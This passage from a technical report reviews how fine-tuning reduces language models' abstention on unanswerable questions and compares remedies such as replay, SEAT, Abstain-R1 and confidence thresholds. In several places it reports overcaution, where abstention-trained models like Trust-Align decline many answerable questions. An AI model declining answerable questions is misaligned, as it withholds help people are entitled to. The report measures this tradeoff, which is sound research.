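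### Which models and subjects the evidence covers

The table lists the main before-and-after comparisons and the direction of the change.

| Subject | Study | Models | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented or recent subjects | Shen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Zero after full fine-tuning |
| Mathematics | Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Fell |
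| Tools | Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Fell sharply |
| Tools | Kovalenko and Redchych | Qwen3, Phi-4-mini and Falcon3, 1.7B to 4B | Fell, held or rose, depending on model and data |
| Documents that may conflict | Mishra and colleagues | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, 7B to 32B | Rose, with abstention examples in the data |
| Questions about images | Zhang | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Fell slightly |
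| Mixed questions | Kirichenko and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B and 70B | Rose overall, fell for underspecified context |

Most of the models tested are Qwen or Llama models, and most have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may not be better at abstaining before fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues measured an average recall of 0.66 for Llama 3.1 Instruct at 8 billion parameters, 0.64 at 70 billion and 0.68 at 405 billion. It is unclear whether larger models lose less during fine-tuning. On the same tool data, Qwen3-1.7B lost more than three times as many points of irrelevance detection as Qwen3-4B, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

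The rows differ in training as well as subject, so they can't be used to tell which subjects are most vulnerable. Shi and colleagues' mathematics runs, for example, used far more data than Zhang's image training. Comparing subjects would require testing one model's abstention on all of them after the same training.

None of these studies compares a model's abstention on medical questions before and after fine-tuning. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models, both open and closed, on multiple-choice questions for doctors and medical students. Each question appeared in four versions, with and without an option to abstain, and with and without the details needed to answer it. The models abstained most when they had the option and the details were missing, but even accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Neither larger size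 nor instruction tuning consistently helped. AbstentionBench includes a medical dataset, MediQ, in which the unanswerable questions omit everything about the patient, and some leading models abstained on almost none of them. Further training could hardly reduce abstention in those models, so a before-and-after study in medicine would need to start with a model that does abstain.

AbstentionBench doesn't cover law, and all of its questions are in English. A model that learned to abstain mainly from English examples might do so less reliably in other languages, and fine-tuning in one language might affect abstention in another. The comparisons in the table don't test either possibility.

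They also leave out the leading closed models of 2026. Outside researchers can test the released versions of these models, as Ling and colleagues did with GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and compare one release with the next. But successive releases may differ in pretraining, post-training and system prompts at once. Only the developers have the checkpoints from each stage, so only they can tell whether abstention fell during a particular round of training and what else changed at the same time.

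## How abstention can be preserved or restored

A developer whose model stops abstaining can change the training data, limit how training alters the weights, change the reward, or control abstention from outside the model without changing its weights. Each remedy can also make the model decline questions it should answer, so its effect on answerable questions matters as much as the gain in abstention recall.

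### Unanswerable problems in reinforcement learning

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their competition mathematics problems with unanswerable ones, rewarded the models for abstaining on them, and otherwise trained as before. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the replacements, as it had for the SUM test. Each cell below shows the result of standard training before the arrow and the result of training on the mixture after it. The first three columns give abstention recall, and the last two give accuracy on school problems (GSM8K) and on 40 problems from a 2023 competition (AMC23).

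| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM | GSM8K | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

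For three of the four models, the mixture raised abstention above its level before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, started with a recall of only 0.30 on UMWP and ended up abstaining far more. The chat models also learned quickly, often levelling off within the first 50 of 200 steps.

With 10% unanswerable problems in the training mixture, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B barely improved at abstaining on mathematics. It may have abstained too rarely at the start to give training much to reinforce. Raising the share to 30% brought its average recall to about 0.9 with little effect on accuracy. The right proportion therefore depends on the model, and too high a proportion reduces accuracy on answerable problems. At 50%, average accuracy on these problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

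At 10%, the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on AMC23 and at most 5 on GSM8K. This fits the reward calculation, in which a small chance of success makes abstaining more attractive. But AMC23's 40 problems are too few to prove it, and some of the lost points could come from new mistakes rather than abstentions.

Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged about 87% of those o3-mini had rewritten to be properly unanswerable. Training on such data will sometimes reward a model for abstaining on a problem that has an answer.

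The score on SelfAware rose from 0.09 to 0.99 even though the training included no factual questions. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they used only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every ordinary factual question would score 1.00. All five of their answerable test sets are mathematical or scientific. Running SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions as well would show whether the models had started to decline factual questions they should answer.

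### Rewriting responses in supervised data

Developers can replace some of the example responses in supervised fine-tuning data with abstentions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this to 1,600 of 64,000 examples (2.5%) from the Tülu 3 data. They kept each instruction, replaced its response with one of 80 stock abstentions, and then trained four base models on the resulting dataset.

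They chose the examples with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let *f* measure how probable the model makes abstentions on a set of 300 questions that call for them, and let ℓ be the training loss on one example. The example's influence is

−∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the loss on that example, ∇*f* is the direction that makes abstention more probable, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. A negative influence means that giving the example more weight should reduce abstention. One such example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its response confidently compared them.

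The table shows the results when Luo and colleagues rewrote the 1,600 examples with the most negative influence, and when they rewrote 1,600 examples chosen at random.

| Model | Recall: original data | Recall: random rewriting | Recall: chosen rewriting | Precision: original data | Precision: chosen rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
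| Gemma3-4B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The choice of examples clearly mattered, although for Gemma3-4B, rewriting the examples with the most positive influence worked better, raising recall to 0.63. Deleting the chosen examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects. So a developer probably can't protect abstention just by filtering out the examples that seem to discourage it.

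The rise in false abstentions is easy to miss because Luo and colleagues report precision instead of a false-abstention rate. Their recall, precision and accuracy figures imply that OLMo2-7B's false-abstention rate rose from about 0.11 to 0.25, while its discrimination (*d*′) went from about 1.1 to 1.0. The model abstained more readily but was no better at distinguishing when it should. This is unsurprising, since the method pairs a chosen instruction with a stock abstention whether or not the instruction has a good answer.

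General ability declined little. OLMo2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, and random rewriting caused a similar fall. The gains were concentrated in answer unknown and false premise, the two scenarios that made up most of the 300 target questions. On underspecified context, chosen rewriting was often less effective than random rewriting. Therefore, a developer who wants abstention in a particular scenario needs to include that scenario in the target.

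### Replay

Replay mixes examples of an earlier behaviour into new training data so that the model doesn't forget it. Shen and colleagues tested it by adding real and synthetic questions that the model had not encountered, each answered with an abstention, to the new facts about invented contracts, invented authors and 2025 news. They used a replay ratio of 1.0, which presumably means one abstention for every new fact.

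Human raters found no abstentions after full fine-tuning on the new facts alone. With replay, the abstention rate was between 0.487 and 0.806, and the models still learned the new facts almost perfectly. Replay is therefore a simple and strong remedy, but not a complete one. The copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct trained with replay still answered the Kevin Farrell question from the start of the report, naming Randy Castillo. Shen and colleagues give no false-abstention rate for the replay copies, so it is unknown how often those models decline questions they could answer.

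### Limiting how the model changes

Shen and colleagues' own method, SEAT, needs no examples of abstention. It changes the training in two ways.

It first freezes 80% of the weights, chosen at random, and trains the rest. If *m* is a list of zeros and ones that marks which weights may change, each training step is

new weights = old weights − *η* × *m* × gradient,

where *η* is the learning rate. Frozen weights have a zero in *m*, so they keep their original values throughout.

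SEAT also makes a copy of each training question in which a random invented name replaces the subject, and penalises the model for responding differently from the original model on that copy. The total loss is

loss on the new facts + *γ* × KL(original model ‖ trained model),

with *γ* = 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the original model gives a 90% chance to an apologetic opening and 10% to a direct answer. If the trained model keeps those probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it reverses them, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or about 1.76.

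Ordinary fine-tuning was so damaging because the model could take the shortcut of never abstaining. The penalty blocks this shortcut by raising the loss when the model fails to abstain on the copies with invented names. The model can keep both loss terms low only if it answers questions about the companies it was fine-tuned on and still abstains on questions about similar companies it was not.

Shen and colleagues compared SEAT with replay and three older methods. The figures are the human raters' abstention scores on the 187 questions about made-up things.

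| Method | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.147 | 0.037 |
| CLoRA | 0.047 | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.209 | 0.246 | 0.267 |
| R-tuning | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.000 | 0.052 | 0.189 | 0.068 |
| Replay | 0.806 | 0.487 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.780 |
| SEAT | 0.954 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

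Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier behaviour, here abstaining on unfamiliar questions. CLoRA restricts LoRA's additions to directions that should have little effect on the model's existing outputs. R-tuning finds training questions that the model can't answer and adds an expression of uncertainty after the answer. R-tuning may be a poor fit for this task because every fact is new to the model and training is meant to make the model state it.

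The failure of EWC is more informative because its aim is close to SEAT's. In another run, Shen and colleagues froze the 80% of weights that mattered most for abstention and left out the penalty on invented names. Llama scored 0.905 after training on the contracts. With EWC, which only discourages changes to such weights, it scored 0.016. Nearly complete memorisation of the contracts may have outweighed EWC's penalty. The 0.905 is somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers used the test questions to decide which weights mattered.

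Both parts of SEAT contribute. On the same model and data, the penalty alone scored 0.630, freezing random weights alone scored 0.806, and the two together scored 0.954. When Shen and colleagues combined the penalty with other ways of choosing which weights to freeze, the score was between 0.941 and 0.954, so choosing them at random is good enough.

Freezing alone seems to protect abstention less well on questions that resemble the training data. When asked for the delivery address in an unseen contract, a copy trained with freezing alone made up an address in Brussels, while the SEAT copy abstained. That is a single example, but in a broader test of the same kind, SEAT copies trained on contracts and asked about invented authors, or the reverse, abstained on 91% to 96% of questions.

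SEAT appears to do little harm to performance on answerable questions. The copies trained with it answered 99.1% of well-known factual questions correctly. After Llama was trained on the contracts, its score rose from 0.510 to 0.576 on TriviaQA, a harder set of trivia questions, and fell from 0.763 to 0.743 on GSM8K. But Shen and colleagues published TriviaQA and GSM8K results for only one copy, and they did not report how often the model wrongly abstains on questions it barely knows, where excessive caution would be most likely.

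SEAT keeps a model close to its original behaviour, so if the model rarely abstained before fine-tuning, as in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, SEAT would preserve that weakness. Shen and colleagues also tested SEAT only on learning new facts, not on reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding a useful abstention

Liang and colleagues used the reward to teach a model both to abstain and to identify what is missing. In one of their examples, a problem defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*. To earn the full reward, the model has to say "I don't know" and explain that the problem never defines *y*. A 3-billion-parameter verifier model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. Every response can also earn a point for following the required format.

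The final model, Abstain-R1, is the version with a one-point penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. Its supervised stage used about 4,600 worked examples. The table compares Abstain-R1 with simpler alternatives on Abstain-Test.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Abstained on unanswerable | Also named what was missing | Abstained on answerable | Accuracy on answerable | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
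| Original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% | −0.43 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% | 0.96 |
| Supervised stage only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 53.3% | 1.54 |
| Both stages (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% | 1.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all the data | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% | 1.49 |

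Abstain-R1 did better than the original model on every reported measure except false abstentions, which rose slightly. Reinforcement learning alone was better than Abstain-R1 at telling answerable from unanswerable questions, but the resulting model rarely explained what was missing. Supervised fine-tuning on all the data produced the most abstentions and explanations, but that model answered fewer questions correctly than Abstain-R1.

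Including five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, achieved most of the gain in abstention without any training, so this is worth trying before any training method.

The improvement was also smaller on Abstain-QA, a test built from other datasets. There, Abstain-R1 abstained on 40.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 30.0% for the original model, and on 16.8% of answerable ones, compared with 15.3%. Abstain-Test draws on the same datasets as the supervised examples, so results on it probably make the method look more general than it is.

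### Prompts and documents

A system prompt is the easiest remedy to apply, and a developer can change it at any time. Kirichenko and colleagues' prompt raised recall on AbstentionBench without significantly reducing precision. Liang and colleagues' five examples had mixed effects on larger models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's abstention rate rose from 56.9% to 66.2% on unanswerable questions and from 11.5% to 15.0% on answerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained no more often and lost 3.6 points of accuracy, but it named the missing information far more often.

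None of these experiments tested whether a prompt can restore abstention that fine-tuning has removed. The evidence is discouraging, because after standard training, Shi and colleagues' models mostly ignored the instruction to say "I don't know". Prompts can also make models abstain too often. Thakur and colleagues tried another benchmark's prompt, which allowed answers only from the supplied documents, and it made models decline many questions they should have answered.

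Unlike most of these remedies, supplying documents can improve both abstention and answering. In DeclineCraft, the *Minecraft* benchmark, supplying five retrieved passages more than tripled the average Correct Abstention Rate and raised answer accuracy from 24.3% to 68.5%. In 33 of the 40 model configurations, models abstained on more of the unanswerable questions and attempted more of the answerable ones.

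More searching reversed part of the gain. When models could request up to two further rounds of retrieval, average correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy rose by less than a point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it found a passage about the Magma Cube and answered from that.

Thakur and colleagues found no significant relationship between correct abstention and a model's size or release date, so switching to a newer or larger model is not a reliable fix either.

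### The case for selective answering

Selective answering also controls abstention from outside the model. The model always drafts an answer, and a separate program withholds it if the estimated confidence is below a threshold. The estimate can come from the probability the model assigned to its words, from asking the model whether its answer is true, or from a probe of its activations. Another common estimate, semantic entropy, measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

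Zhang and colleagues, who proposed comparing models at the same coverage, argue that this approach can match or beat training a model to abstain. Their argument rests on an exact formula for the share of given answers that are wrong:

risk = *r*₀ ÷ *c* − *A* − *D* × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*

Here *r*₀ is the error rate when the original model answers everything, and *c* is coverage. *A* is the net number of errors that training corrects, as a share of the answers given, and *D* is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the original model got 40 wrong. The trained model withheld answers to 20 questions, including 15 that the original got wrong, and corrected a net 4 errors on the rest. The formula gives 0.40 ÷ 0.80 − 4 ÷ 80 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.2625, which is 21 errors in 80 answers.

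TruthRL is a reinforcement learning method that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. When the researchers instead used word probabilities to decide which of the original model's answers to withhold, the figure was 59.5%, and with semantic entropy it was 84.6%. A good confidence estimate such as semantic entropy was therefore about as effective as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold, and TruthRL's remaining advantage was that it had learned to answer better.

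If so, a developer can train a model purely for accuracy and add the threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Because this reward discourages abstention, they used a probe after training to decide when the model should abstain. At matched coverage, their average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than R-tuning's and 9.4 lower than UCPO's (another reinforcement learning method).

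Developers can also change how often the system answers by raising or lowering the threshold, whereas TruthRL's answer rate hardly moved even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but training a new probe on the updated model largely made up for this.

The main limitation is that every question in these experiments has an answer. The results show that selective answering works well for questions whose answers a model doesn't know, but they don't show that it works for questions nobody can answer. If asked when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, a model may be quite confident in the date it gives, and a confidence threshold would let that answer through.

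A threshold also gives no reason for withholding an answer, whereas Abstain-R1 tells the user that *y* is undefined, so the user can fix the question. Semantic entropy requires generating several answers to every question, and a probe requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of closed models don't have. The advantage over TruthRL was fairly narrow too, with a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons.

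Some of these objections apply to the signal used to decide when to abstain, rather than to the idea of making that decision outside the model. Zhang's probe on the fine-tuned image model estimated whether a question was answerable, not whether the answer was correct, and it raised abstention considerably while risking few correct answers. A system could therefore use two thresholds, one for confidence in the answer and one for answerability. Training the model to explain its abstentions would still be worthwhile where users can act on the explanation.

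### The cost of training models to abstain

DeclineCraft independently evaluates models that developers fine-tuned specifically to abstain. With five retrieved passages, Trust-Align 7B's Correct Abstention Rate rose from 57.0% before fine-tuning to 89.7% after, but the fine-tuned model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B's rate rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, and the fine-tuned model attempted 43.6% of the answerable questions.

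On the 300 unanswerable questions, Trust-Align 7B gained about 98 correct abstentions. On the 700 answerable ones, its accuracy fell by the equivalent of about 234 correct answers. The smaller model gained about 161 correct abstentions and lost the equivalent of 185 correct answers. Some of the extra abstentions on answerable questions also prevented wrong answers, which matters if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. But in most uses, answerable questions probably make up more than the 70% in this test, which would make the tradeoff worse.

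Thakur and colleagues plotted both Trust-Align models and Abstain-R1 against 40 configurations of other models. All three lay on or near the frontier, which is the highest correct abstention the other models achieved at each attempt rate. Matching much larger models is respectable for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, but none of the three clearly exceeded the frontier. Neither SEAT nor Shi and colleagues' mixture has been tested on the benchmark, and both should be, because their published results provide little evidence about false abstention.

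### A regression test for fine-tuning

A regression test checks that a change to software hasn't broken something that used to work. A developer can run one for abstention with a few hundred answerable questions and a few hundred unanswerable ones.

1. Collect at least 300 unanswerable questions from several scenarios. AbstentionBench has a fast mode that takes 100 questions from each of 18 datasets, which Luo and colleagues found practical for ten checkpoints of each model.
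2. Add at least 300 answerable questions that the original model gets right, including difficult ones, in a similar style to the unanswerable questions.
3. Write a separate set of near neighbours by putting invented names into the training questions. A model that has learned about one contract should still abstain when asked about another.
4. Run the original model and several checkpoints under identical conditions, with and without explicit permission to abstain.
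5. Use one judge throughout, and have people check about 100 of its labels.
6. Calculate recall, the false-abstention rate, *d*′ and the criterion. Measure accuracy and a few unrelated abilities as well.
7. Count the unanswerable questions on which the model stopped abstaining (*s*) and those on which it started (*t*).

The last step tests whether a fall in recall could be due to chance. If the model were equally likely to switch in either direction, (*s* − *t*) ÷ √(*s* + *t*) would rarely exceed 2. Suppose recall on 300 questions falls by 6 points because 30 questions switched from abstention to answer and 12 switched the other way. The result is 18 ÷ √42, or 2.8, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the numbers were 78 and 60, recall would fall by the same 6 points, but the result would be only 1.5.

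The developer should set the acceptable losses before training, including a limit on false abstentions, and then choose a remedy based on what changed. If recall and false abstentions both fell while *d*′ held steady, the model has mainly become more likely to answer, and a prompt or an external threshold may be enough. If *d*′ fell substantially, the developer should consider retraining with abstention examples or with SEAT's restrictions. If results got worse only on the near neighbours, SEAT's penalty on invented names addresses that problem directly. If false abstentions rose, adding more abstention examples would probably raise them further, so the developer should first look for stock refusals in the training data.
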